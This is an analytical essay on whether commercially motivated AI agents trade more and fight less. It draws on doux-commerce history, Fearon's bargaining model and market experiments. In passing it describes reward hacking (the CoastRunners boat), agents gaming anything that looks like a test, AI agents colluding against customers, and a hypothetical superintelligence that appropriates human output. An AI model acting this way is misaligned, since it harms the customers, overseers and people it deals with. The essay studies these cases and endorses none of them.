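# Do Commercially Motivated AI Agents Favor Exchange over Conflict?

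## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

People have argued that trade promotes peace since at least the eighteenth century, when Montesquieu and others held that commerce makes people gentler. A newer version of the claim is that an AI agent pursuing profit is less prone to destructive conflict than one pursuing an ideal or a fixed state of the world, because other parties can pay the profit-seeker not to fight and because it loses customers if it does.

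AI agents already trade for people. *Project Deal* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a week-long office marketplace in which the company's Claude models bought and sold goods for 69 employees. The agents negotiated without human intervention and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The goods were things like a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, but the same methods suit larger purchases. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes an agent that compares insurance policies, negotiates with the providers and completes the purchase. It warns that design decisions being made now will determine whose interests such agents put first. Many of them will presumably work for someone's profit, so it matters whether the profit motive makes them easier or harder to live with.

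In its strongest form, the claim is that an agent that wants only money should fight less often than one committed to a cause. The reasoning is that an agent motivated only by money has no stake in who wins, so its disputes are only about amounts of money, and fighting is expensive and drives away potential customers. It will therefore fight only when fighting pays more, after costs, than the best deal on offer. Because the claim compares agents with different motives, one profit-seeking agent sabotaging a competitor would not refute it. Peaceful sales, however numerous, are not evidence for it if agents with other motives would have made the same sales.

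### Three motives and one computing cluster

Suppose two AI agents want the same computing cluster, a large bank of processors that only one of them can control.

Suppose two AI agents each want the same cluster in order to earn money. These agents have a *commercial motive*, meaning that they aim to increase their own money or resources and care about the rest of the world only as it affects that total. If the cluster would earn one of them $10 million and the other $8 million, the first could pay the second $5 million for it. Both would then be better off than if they fought over it with even odds and damaged the hardware.

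An *ideal-driven agent* wants others to live, believe or act in a certain way, and not only to hold resources itself. One such agent might want to use the cluster to persuade people to give up meat, while the other wants to persuade them to keep eating it. The $5 million would then settle the dispute less easily, because each agent cares what the other does with the cluster, and the payment would fund the opposing campaign. The difficulty depends largely on the causes. If one agent were campaigning about meat and the other about adult literacy, they could split the processor hours about as easily as two firms.

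Finally, suppose each agent has one fixed task, a calculation that needs the whole cluster for all of March. This is an *end-state goal*, one that is satisfied only if the world reaches a particular condition. Half the cluster is worthless to either agent, and money helps only if there is another cluster to rent. But by April the winner has no further use for the machines and no reason to guard them, unlike an agent that could keep renting them out.

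Real agents won't fit these categories neatly. An agent told to reach $1 million by Friday has an end-state goal, even though the goal is a sum of money. Since money helps with almost any project, an ideal-driven agent may spend most of its time earning it. An observer could distinguish that agent from a commercially motivated one only when someone offers to pay it to abandon its cause.

### Peace between agents and harm to everyone else

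An *exchange* is a transfer that both sides accept because each expects to end up better off than if the other did nothing. An agent that pays a rival not to wipe its files is being extorted, even though it accepts the deal, because it would have been better off if the rival had done nothing.

*Destructive conflict* is an attempt to win by force, sabotage or threat that uses up resources the parties could have shared. Crashing a rival's jobs on the cluster counts, but undercutting its prices does not, even if the rival goes out of business. *Appropriation* means taking what others have produced, by force, theft or fraud, instead of producing or buying it. It can happen without a fight, as when an agent siphons off 2 percent of somebody's processor hours without their noticing.

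*Collusion*, coordination between competitors that benefits them at the expense of customers or other outsiders, is the awkward case. Suppose the two agents each own a cluster and rent it out at $2 an hour, roughly what it costs to run. They agree to charge $3. Neither has attacked the other, and both make more money. Customers who keep renting pay an extra dollar an hour, and a customer willing to pay at most $2.50 stops renting. A researcher who counted only fights between the agents would record this cartel as a success. An agent that will take money to stop fighting will presumably also take it to stop competing, so the trait that was supposed to make commercial agents peaceful can also lead them to collude.

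Any test of the claim therefore needs to count separately how often agents trade, how often they harm each other, and how often they cooperate in ways that harm outsiders. A result on one of these is weak evidence about the other two.

### What the agent wants and how much it already trades

The claim that commerce brings peace can be about motives or circumstances. In the motive version, agents that want money fight less than agents that want something else, given the same surroundings. In the circumstances version, agents that already trade with each other have more to lose from a fight, whatever they want. For example, a missionary society that buys its paper from a rival sect's mill has a reason to keep the peace, although neither group cares much about money.

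If the motive version is right, a developer can reduce conflict by choosing an agent's goal, whereas if the circumstances version is right, reducing conflict depends on markets, contracts and courts. The two versions are also partly at odds, because the better trade keeps the peace among agents with all sorts of goals, the less difference a commercial goal makes.

Most of the human evidence concerns circumstances. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article by a lawyer and a philosopher, collects a fair sample of it. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite.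 All of this research measured the effects of exposure to trade, and none of it sorted cities or states by how much they cared about money. The stock-trading experiment hints at a connection between the two versions of the claim, since exposure to a market seems to have shifted what people voted for, but it began by changing their circumstances.

A clean test of the motive version would keep the agents, the cluster and the rules the same and change only the goal. It would also have to make theft, sabotage and collusion as available as trade, because an agent with no way to attack cannot show restraint. Anthropic's marketplace does not meet this second condition, since its agents could list items, make offers and close deals but could not seize anything. Historians cannot change a state's motive and rerun history, but researchers can quickly change an AI agent's goal and repeat the test, which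 is a large part of the appeal of studying AI agents.

### A profit motive in a prompt

Most commercially motivated AI agents are *LLM agents*, large language models given a goal, memory and tools that let them act over many steps. Their "profit motive" is usually just a sentence or two in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer writes before the agent starts work. The same is true in simulations such as Vending-Bench Arena, where agents run competing vending machines.

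Training has already shaped a model before anyone instructs it to maximize profit. Salib and Goldstein stress that developers give AI systems goals only indirectly. Developers reward behavior that correlates with what they want, and the system may learn a related but different goal. In one of their examples, an AI was supposed to learn to race a boat in the video game CoastRunners. Its reward came from hitting balloons along the course, and it learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same balloons repeatedly instead of finishing the race. A language model instructed to maximize profit may likewise pursue a mixture of that goal and whatever training happened to reward, such as pleasing the user or scoring well on anything that looks like a test.

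Instructions can have little effect on how agents negotiate, as in one small example from Anthropic's experiment. Some employees asked for a friendly negotiator and others for a hard one, and the agents' system prompts included these preferences. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the effect was no longer significant after controlling for asking price. Changing the model had a clearer effect. Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model, got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller than Claude Haiku 4.5 and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12.

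This is thin evidence about motives. Bargaining style is not a goal, the agents were trading on behalf of colleagues, and they could follow instructions about tone (one haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy). Still, it is a reason for caution about experiments that vary only the prompt. An agent told to make money may behave decently because of its safety training, or cheat because of a habit of chasing scores that it had before the experiment. Comparing a profit prompt with a different prompt on the same model removes some of this uncertainty, because the training is the same in both cases. But the comparison measures the effect of the instruction, which may differ from the effect of the motive.

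### Who has argued it for AI

The circumstances version has had defenders for well over a decade. In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compared choosing future robots to choosing a country to move to. A sensible emigrant looks for a place where people want their skills and the law limits predation, and pays little attention to how the inhabitants answer surveys about values. If robots get what they want mainly through trade, he concluded, "you shouldn't much care what exactly they want." In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he noted that people already use trade, contract, law and treaties to keep the peace with those who differ from them. But his conclusion about what robots want assumes that they mainly trade, which means that some law or balance of power has already discouraged them from taking.

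Salib and Goldstein turn the thought into a model and propose that AIs be given the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They begin with a one-time game between humans and an AI whose goals conflict. A lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim nothing, mutual attack yields 1,000 each, and mutual restraint yields 3,000 each, so each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. Enforceable contracts add a second game, in which the two sides trade, for example, a new vaccine for computing time. Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but they can repeat it, and after 1,667 rounds each has gained more from trade than the lone attacker's 5,000.

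The model leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally only mean more rounds, which seems too optimistic. If each side values the next round at a fraction *d* of the current one, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. On these numbers, which they call schematic, any less patient agent gains by attacking a trading partner, however long the game could last. They also concede that the argument fails once humans have nothing left that an AI wants to buy.

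The model hardly depends on the AI's goal. The AI could want paperclips or converts, as long as it needs computing power to get them. The same is true of an argument by the economist Garett Jones, which *AGI and War*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports and disputes. Jones argues that the powerful today would rather trade with the weak than destroy them, so still more powerful AIs should also prefer trade. The post replies that destroying human workers is wasteful now because most of the value of production goes to them, and that advanced AI would change this.

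Something closer to a commercial agent appears in Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. His AI gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc, which humans own. Stealing pays it more than buying, and buying pays more than stealing followed by punishment. So it buys if humans would really punish a theft, and they will do so only when the theft would hurt them more than the punishing. Against an AI too strong for any punishment, Thompson finds restraint of a grimmer sort. If people can flee to a rival AI, a patient one skims a portion of their output so that they stay. If the AIs collude and there is nowhere to flee, a patient one taxes people as an autocrat would. In neither case does it buy anything. Thompson presents this as good news, and next to extinction it is, but it is appropriation all the same. (Strictly speaking, his AI seeks resources only as a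 means to something else, such as paperclips.)

There is much less on motive itself. *AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage* links trade to a type of goal. It argues that to keep trading with humans, AIs need a "ceaseless objective", one with no maximum, so that their time always has a better use than the jobs humans could do for them. A commercial motive fits that description. But an agent that can always use more can also gain from stealing more, unlike one that has finished its task.

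*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* comes closest to covering the other half of the comparison, ideal-driven agents. It argues that fanatics' sacred values and hostility to outsiders often preclude compromise, and that fanatics may even welcome conflict. But it is about human fanatics, who are an extreme case. None of these works compares how much a profit-seeking AI and an ideal-driven one would fight, so anyone who wants to argue that motive affects how much an AI fights has to combine evidence from separate works.

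Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with differing values who compete for power may each expect to do better by compromising than by continuing to fight for a winner-takes-all prize. His main example is people whose overriding aim is to reduce suffering. On his account, even they should compromise, which complicates the claim because their reason for doing so does not depend on a commercial motive.

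## The eighteenth-century argument that commerce makes people gentle

The French judge and philosopher Montesquieu put forward both the motive version and the circumstances version of the claim in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), without separating them. Historians call his thesis *doux commerce*, French for "gentle commerce": trade softens people's manners and favors peace between nations. (Montesquieu wrote of gentle manners but never used the phrase itself, as Schumacher points out in a study of the philosopher David Hume.)

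### Mutual need and gentle manners

In Book XX, Montesquieu argued that two nations that trade come to need each other, because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. He concluded that peace is "the natural effect of trade". This is the circumstances version of the argument, since it works the same way whatever the two nations want. The argument is incomplete because, although both nations lose if the trade stops, a nation that conquers its supplier may go on getting the goods without paying for them. It holds only if war would destroy what the trade provides, or would cost more than buying it.

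Montesquieu argued separately that trade makes manners gentler because people learn how others live, compare those customs with their own, and lose their most destructive prejudices. He thought it "almost a general rule" that commerce and gentle manners occur together. Even if they do, this is weak evidence that commerce causes the gentleness, because merchants prefer to settle where they are less likely to be robbed.

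Eighteenth-century writers said little about how commerce was supposed to make people gentler. The economist Albert Hirschman (1982), in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, found the most detailed account in Samuel Ricard's handbook for merchants, first published in 1704. According to Ricard, a merchant learns to be honest and prudent because he cannot succeed otherwise. He gives up vice, or at least hides it, "for fear of damaging his credit standing". On this account, concern for reputation could make merchants behave better with little change in their character.

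A good reputation matters most with customers and lenders. The sociologist Georg Simmel, whom Hirschman also discusses, noticed that competing for a third person's favor makes competitors very attentive to what that person wants. Competition gives them no particular reason to be kind to each other.

Montesquieu himself had a reservation, writing that commerce unites nations but does not unite individuals in the same way. In his view, people who live entirely by the spirit of commerce do even the smallest kindness only for money. Trade gives them a sense of "exact justice", which keeps them from robbing anyone but also from putting another person's interests ahead of their own. He thought hospitality was rare in trading countries and common among wandering peoples. The traders he describes are cold but safe to live near, which would be enough for the claim about AI agents, since that claim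 is only that they fight less.

He came closest to the motive version when he recommended trading with a nation "that seeks to gain, and not to conquer", because such a nation has to be faithful and peaceable. Yet he also described a trading nation, evidently England, whose people are so jealous about trade that the prosperity of others pains them more than their own pleases them. They have also subdued a neighbor, evidently Ireland, whose good ports and products they envied, and they keep it dependent.

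### Calm interests and violent passions

Hirschman had reconstructed the argument about motives in an earlier book, *The Passions and the Interests* (1977). On his account, many thinkers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries no longer believed that sermons and moral philosophy could restrain the powerful. They looked instead for a passion that could counter the more dangerous ones, and settled on the desire for money. Earlier moralists had condemned this desire as avarice, but it was now called by the milder name "interest".

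A person can always use more money, so the desire for it continues day after day, while anger flares up and dies down. Someone who wants money also has to calculate, which makes his behavior easier to predict. People who fought for glory or honor seemed neither steady nor predictable. The economist Luigino Bruni (2025) illustrates Hirschman's contrast with the duel. A man who put an infinite value on his honor would rather die than live with an insult, so no payment could settle the matter. But two merchants who quarrel over a late shipment can usually agree on a sum to settle it. The modern idea that others can buy off a profit-seeking agent rests on much the same contrast.

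The Scottish economist James Steuart applied the idea to rulers in *An Inquiry into the Principles of Political Oeconomy* (1767). He compared a modern economy to a watch, which breaks if handled roughly, and called such an economy the most effective bridle ever invented "against the folly of despotism". A king who seizes goods or changes the law on a whim ruins the trade that provides his revenue. Montesquieu made a more specific argument about bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay. Merchants could use these bills to move their wealth abroad, out of a prince's reach, so princes gained less by robbing them and had to govern more moderately.

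However, a ruler may prefer to do without trade. Spector's dictionary entry on Montesquieu's view of commerce cites his example of Russia, where the financial dealings that commerce needs conflicted with all the laws of a despotic state. She concludes that commerce cannot impose freedom. The restraint Steuart described therefore works only on a ruler who already depends on merchants.

The argument has four premises, all open to doubt: the desire for money is calm, makes people predictable, prevails over their other passions, and gives those with influence over war a reason to prefer peace.

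In 1768 the Neapolitan economist Antonio Genovesi disputed, in his commentary on Montesquieu, that commerce has a calming effect. In a passage quoted by Bruni, he wrote that trade is "a great source of war" because it is jealous, "and jealousy arms men". Hume had complained ten years earlier that states treated their neighbors' prosperity as a threat. *Trading Our Way out of War* (Vieira, 2018) describes how the German philosopher Fichte proposed in 1800 to end this jealousy by having states become self-sufficient and abolish all trade with each other.

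But a jealous trader wants to be ahead of his rivals, so Genovesi's objection applies less to an agent that only wants more money for itself. The objection still has some force, because when two sellers compete for the same customers, one's gain is often the other's loss, which gives even a seller who feels no jealousy a reason to want the rival gone.

Adam Smith gave a different reason to doubt that the desire for money is calm. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he argued that people pursue wealth beyond their basic needs mainly so that others will notice and admire them. If so, the desire for money is largely vanity and cannot be a calm alternative to the passions. Hirschman thought Smith had in effect erased the distinction between interests and passions.

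Hirschman quotes the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who called interest "what is least constant in the world". This is compatible with the eighteenth-century view that interest makes people predictable, though it seems to contradict it, because the aim of making money stays constant while the best way to make it changes with prices. A neighbor who wants only money will keep the peace as long as peace is profitable, and others must know what he stands to gain to predict when he will stop.

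The third premise, that the desire for money prevails over other passions, may be the weakest. The Spanish conquistadors wanted gold and glory, and they could get both through conquest.

### Merchants who profited from war

Smith also gave reasons to doubt that merchants prefer peace. In *Of Systems of Political Economy*, Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he agreed that commerce ought to be "a bond of union and friendship" among nations, but wrote that it had become "the most fertile source of discord and animosity". He blamed merchants and manufacturers who wanted monopolies and had taught the public to see a neighboring nation's gain as its own loss. He thought their jealousy had damaged the peace of Europe as much as the ambition of kings had.

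*Do Not Take Peace for Granted* (Paganelli and Schumacher, 2019) collects Smith's reasons for fearing that commercial nations would fight more often and for longer. In a farming society, most of the men have to fight and must be home for the harvest, so wars are short. A commercial society can pay a small professional army to fight all year while everyone else keeps working. It can also borrow to fund the war, so taxpayers barely notice the cost at first. Smith described people who lived far from the fighting, enjoyed reading about it in the newspapers and were disappointed when peace ended their entertainment. Borrowing for war complicates Steuart's argument, because the financial markets that were supposed to restrain rulers also helped pay for their armies.

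Merchants pressed governments to fight for their monopolies. Smith wrote that Britain had spent more than £200 million on its last two wars solely to protect a colonial monopoly that slightly raised the prices British producers could charge.

The merchants in this account acted from rational calculation rather than passion. They collected the profits of monopoly while other people paid for the wars, so war was a cheap way for them to make money. A commercial motive discourages fighting only as far as the profit-seeker bears the cost. The chartered trading companies, which kept their own armies, bore more of that cost and fought anyway. Smith did not conclude that nations should trade less. He doubted that anyone could cure merchants of their "monopolizing spirit", but he thought it would be easy to stop them from disturbing other people's peace. His recommendation was about who should have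 power over policy, whatever merchants want.

Slavery is a more serious objection. Hirschman remarked in his 1977 book on how strange it was that people praised gentle commerce while the slave trade was at its peak. Ships carried about 6.5 million captives away from Africa between 1701 and 1800, according to estimates in the SlaveVoyages database. The traders sought profit, used contracts, credit and insurance, and often dealt peacefully with one another, but they treated the captives as goods, with no say in any of these exchanges.

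In *Rival Interpretations*, Hirschman adds that the violence of commercial expansion fell mainly on societies in Africa, Asia and America. He suggests that Europeans stopped believing in gentle commerce only when the Industrial Revolution caused similar upheaval in Europe. Merchants' good manners toward each other were therefore poor evidence of how commerce affected everyone else.

Defenders of commerce have sometimes blamed the violence on remnants of an older society. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, for example, argued shortly after the First World War that imperialism was a habit left over from the age of warrior aristocracies. His claim is hard to test, because almost every commercial society has had some old elite to blame. It may explain part of the desire for conquest, but it explains the slave trade poorly, because shippers and planters used violence to supply a growing market for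 sugar and tobacco.

### Experiments on markets and morals

Nineteenth-century critics argued the opposite, that markets wear away the honesty and trust on which they depend. In *Rival Interpretations*, Hirschman answered that both sides could be right. Regular dealing builds trust and empathy, while the habit of calculation spreads into the rest of life, so markets would use up a society's moral basis and renew it at the same time. He accepted that this view has less predictive power than its rivals. Making predictions from it requires measuring both effects, which researchers have since tried to do.

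*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports experiments with about 2,100 people in 15 populations, including foragers, herders, farmers and wage workers. In the simplest experiment, the dictator game, a player received a sum of money and decided how much to give to an anonymous person from the same community. The researchers measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that it bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who bought almost none of their food, gave about a quarter of the money on average. People in rural Missouri, who bought all of theirs, gave nearly half. Across the three games in the study, an increase of 20 percentage points in market integration was associated with offers roughly 2 to 3 percentage points higher.

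This fits the idea that people who deal with strangers every day learn to treat them fairly. But nobody assigned the Hadza to live without markets, and communities that were already fair to strangers may have found it easier to trade. The recipients also belonged to the giver's own community, so the result is weak evidence of how people treat outsiders.

Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco (2023) addressed some of these problems in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, a study of 13 villages in Greenland where some residents earn wages and others live mostly by hunting and fishing. They gave people a chance to break a rule for money at someone else's expense. Within the same village, people who took part in the market were more honest toward anonymous others and treated outsiders about as well as fellow villagers, while people who did not take part favored their fellow villagers.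 This is still a correlation, but it comes closer to what Montesquieu had in mind.

*Morals and Markets* (Armin Falk and Nora Szech, 2013) reports the best-known experiment against the idea that commerce makes people gentle. Some participants could either accept €10, in which case the experimenters would kill a healthy mouse, or refuse the money and save it. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died.) About 46 percent took the money. Other participants traded in a market, where a seller had a mouse in his care and a buyer had €20. If they agreed on a price, the seller received that amount, the buyer kept the rest, and the mouse was killed. With one buyer and one seller, about 72 percent of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. With several of each, about 76 percent were.

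In effect, the two traders cooperated at the expense of an outsider, and more people were willing to do this than to accept the same bargain alone. Falk and Szech suggested that this is because traders share the guilt, see others trading, and, in a larger market, can think that someone else will make the deal if they do not.

Critics soon noticed that the traders also had ten rounds in which to give in, while the people deciding alone chose only once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir reproduced the original pattern, then added conditions to separate the effect of the market from that of repetition. They concluded that repeated decisions, rather than market interaction as such, explained the decline.

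A much larger project also found little harm from competition, which is only one feature of markets. For *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), Christoph Huber and colleagues invited research teams to design their own tests of whether competition makes people behave worse, then ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behavior worse by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The results varied a good deal between designs, so a researcher who ran just one of these experiments could easily have drawn too strong a conclusion in either direction.

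None of these experiments involved violence. The best evidence on violence is *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, a study of Indian towns by the economist Saumitra Jha (2013). Salib and Goldstein's remark about trade between Hindus and Muslims is based on this study. Jha compared towns that had been overseas trading ports in the Middle Ages with other towns. Although the former ports were more religiously mixed, which might have led to more conflict, they were about one-fifth as prone to Hindu-Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950, and still only half as prone between 1950 and 1995.

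Peaceful towns might have attracted trade in the first place, so Jha used the location of medieval natural harbors, many of which have since silted up. A harbor made a town more likely to become a port but, he argued, had no other obvious connection with riots centuries later. The approach depends on that assumption, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

Jha thought the peace depended on more than trade alone. Muslim merchants had special access to Indian Ocean shipping, partly because of the pilgrimage to Mecca, so they offered a service that Hindus could not easily provide for themselves. The service was also hard to seize, because it depended on contacts spread across the ocean. The two groups had ways of sharing the gains, and the local institutions they built to support their trade outlasted Muslim dominance of it. This explanation predicts less tolerance where two groups sell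 the same thing, or where one can take over the other's business by force. It depends on what each group could offer the other, and does not require medieval merchants to have cared more about money than their inland neighbors did.

### Agents with no passions to tame

The thinkers Hirschman studied recommended the desire for money because it seemed safer than a prince's desire for glory. Much of their case does not apply to an AI agent told to make money, because the agent does not need greed to keep it from seeking glory. A developer could instead tell the agent to finish a task and then stop, and the eighteenth-century argument gives no reason to think that a desire for ever more money is safer than that.

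Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of pride and revenge, so these agents could act proudly or vengefully whether or not they feel anything. Their owners certainly have passions. An owner who hates a competitor could use a tireless, even-tempered agent to ruin it, while staying as far from the fighting as Smith's newspaper readers.

The argument about predictability applies better to AI agents. An agent that wanted only money, and not the admiration it brings, would fit the theory of calm interest better than Smith's vain merchants did. Others could predict that it would steal whenever stealing was profitable, but that prediction would help them only if they could make stealing unprofitable.

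The claim that commerce softens manners is the part of the argument that applies least to AI agents. In most LLM agents, the underlying model does not change while the agent works, so a month of honest trading would not make the agent gentler, except through whatever it stored in memory. Developers could train a model on the record of its deals, but the effect would depend on what they rewarded.

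Ricard's argument about credit does not require anyone's character to change, so it could work for an agent that customers recognize and that cannot start again under a new name. Hirschman observes that the economist's ideal market of many anonymous buyers and sellers leaves no room for people to get to know each other. A market of disposable software agents could have the same defect.

Jha's conditions also don't depend on feelings. Two agents have a reason to keep the peace if each provides something the other needs but can't copy or seize, and if they can divide the gains. The condition about copying may be the hardest for AI agents to meet. Nobody could steal a medieval merchant's contacts in a dozen ports, but if an agent's whole service is software, another agent can copy it after a single theft.

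## Why goals that can be divided are easier to settle

One of Jha's conditions for lasting peace, that the two sides can divide the gains, is also central to how political scientists explain war. A war destroys things the two sides could have shared. If both foresee this, they should be able to agree in advance on roughly the division that the war would produce, and share what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them from agreeing. His answers help distinguish the fights that a commercial motive would prevent from those it would not.

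### Deals that beat fighting

Suppose two sides, A and B, want a prize worth 1, such as a month's use of the computing cluster. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*. Whoever wins, A loses *cA* and B loses *cB* from the fighting itself. On average, A gets *p* − *cA* from a fight and B gets 1 − *p* − *cB*.

They could instead agree that A takes a share *x* and B takes the rest. A prefers this to fighting if *x* is above *p* − *cA*, and B prefers it if *x* is below *p* + *cB*. The shares between these limits make up the *bargaining range*, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. The range is *cA* + *cB* wide, so it exists whenever fighting is costly.

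For example, suppose A would win a fight with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A can expect 0.5 from fighting and B can expect 0.3, so any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than fighting. The model doesn't require the deal to be fair, so a peaceful settlement can still be extortion, as it would be if B owned the whole cluster and gave up half of it to avoid an attack.

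The prize in Fearon's model can be money, territory, or the share of a population that adopts some belief. The model requires only that each side prefers more to less, that they can divide the prize finely, and that neither likes gambling, meaning that a sure half is at least as good to them as an even chance of all or nothing. A missionary agent that wants as many converts as possible could meet these conditions as well as a firm does. This counts against the motive version of the claim, since two agents with opposed ideals can also have a bargaining range.

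The range may be much narrower for devoted agents, though, because Fearon measures the cost of fighting relative to what the winner would gain. Suppose a fight would cost each agent $1 million in damaged hardware. That is a cost of 0.1 to an agent that expects to earn $10 million from the cluster, but only 0.01 to an agent so devoted to its cause that it would give up $100 million for the cluster. Two agents this devoted would have a range from 0.59 to 0.61.

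A deal is still possible in principle, but a small mistake can rule one out. The range disappears when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 + *cA* + *cB*. The two commercial agents can therefore be overconfident by a combined 20 percentage points and still find a deal, while the two devoted agents can be overconfident by only 2. This may be the model's best support for the motive version, but it depends on how much the agents care. A mild ideal would leave the range wide, and a cluster that could earn $100 million in profit would narrow it for two firms as well.

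### Goals that need a minimum share

Now suppose each agent has an end-state goal that requires some minimum share of the cluster. A smaller share is useless to it, and a larger one adds nothing. If both agents need 0.4 of the cluster, any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 satisfies both completely. They have less to argue about than two profit-seekers, who would each want the remaining 0.2.

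If each needs 0.7, no split satisfies both, because together they need 1.4. At least one agent would get nothing useful from any division, and it would rather fight if it had a reasonable chance of winning. End-state goals are therefore easy to settle when the minimum shares add up to 1 or less, and hard when they add up to more. (A very demanding goal can also prevent a fight. An agent that needs 95 percent of the processors gains nothing by winning a battle that wrecks 10 percent of them.)

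An agent told to make $1 million by Friday can have the same problem. If any smaller sum counts as failure, it would turn down a guaranteed $650,000 for a gamble on the full amount. This makes it risk-seeking below its target, which violates Fearon's assumption that neither side is risk-seeking.

Two agents that each need 0.7 could still avoid a fight by drawing lots for the whole cluster. If the draw gave A a 0.6 chance of winning, A could expect 0.6 and B 0.4, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from fighting. Both would prefer any draw that gave A a chance between 0.5 and 0.7, which matches the range of shares they would both prefer to fighting if the cluster could be divided. Fearon mentions that Mafia families apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

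A side payment can also settle a dispute over something that can't be divided. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war with Spain. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because such solutions usually exist. He thought the better question was why leaders do not use them. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, the two candidate princes could in theory have taken turns, but Fearon pointed out that this would have broken too many conventions to be workable.

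Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility never explains a war by itself. A war is a kind of lottery, and both sides would prefer to draw lots at the same odds and avoid the destruction. But if A wins the draw, B has nothing and could still expect 0.3 from a fight, so it has a reason to break the agreement. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. The result of the draw would hold without outside enforcement if possession of the cluster made A much stronger. On these numbers, B would stop gaining from an attack once A's chance of winning the war reached 0.9.

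A commercial agent has a clear advantage here, because enough money can always replace the cluster. An ideal-driven agent may refuse a payment even when the deal would not help the opposing cause, because it sees taking the money as betraying its own cause.

### Payments for something sacred

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied how people react to being paid for such a betrayal. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its ally Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed compromise on the issues in question. Some, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, opposed it no matter how much their people would benefit. They made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about 80 percent of the refugees.

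Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one of the experiments with settlers, the basic deal had Israel give up 99 percent of the West Bank and absorb no Palestinian refugees. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third left out the money but had the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. The basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel, so this concession was almost purely symbolic.

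Adding money to the deal made people who were not absolutists less angry about it and less inclined to support violence against it, as an economist would expect. Among absolutists, it increased both outrage and support for violence. The same pattern appeared among the students and the refugees. Some versions offered a life free of violence instead of money, and that also backfired.

The absolutists would not sell a sacred value, but they were more willing to compromise on it if the other side made a symbolic concession by giving up one of its own. The concession cut the odds of intense support for a violent response by about three-quarters among settlers, and the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half among students. Participants did not think it made the deal any more likely to succeed, so they seem to have cared about the sacrifice itself.

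These were reactions to imaginary deals, and people who say in a survey that they support violence may never take part in it. Still, the results show that an extra dollar can make an offer worse for an absolutist, which can never happen with an agent that wants only money. *What Sustains Wars* concludes that programs that mainly try to buy off committed fighters could well backfire. But not all ideal-driven agents react this way. About half of the settlers and students held strong political views and responded to compensation anyway.

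Even in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, both publics may prefer some deals to the status quo. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, asked representative samples of 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank packages covering eight issues, including settlements, water rights and access to holy sites. Each issue could either change in a specified way or stay as it was, which made 256 possible packages. The researchers estimated that both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo.

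This supports Fearon's point that linking several issues can make a dispute divisible. But the estimates describe average preferences, and they rest on the assumption that people will trade one issue against another, which an absolutist refuses to do. A deal could be popular on average and still face violent opposition from a minority. The survey also dates from spring 2022, before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza.

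AI agents should not have a price for everything. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as help with building a biological weapon, and want them to refuse however large the payment. Being absolutist about weapons makes such an agent safer for everyone else.

### Reasons to bluff

Two agents that want only money can still fight if each has private information about its strength or its costs. Suppose again that A would win with probability 0.6 at a cost of 0.1. This time A makes a single demand, which B can accept or resist by force. A does not know B's cost of fighting, but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is 0.3 and a 40 percent chance that it is 0.1.

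A could safely demand 0.7, which B would accept whether its cost of fighting is high or low. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if its cost is high. Otherwise they fight, and A can expect 0.5. The larger demand brings A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Because this is more than 0.7, a money-maximizer making the calm calculation that eighteenth-century writers admired demands 0.9 and runs a 40 percent risk of a fight that will leave both sides worse off than a deal would.

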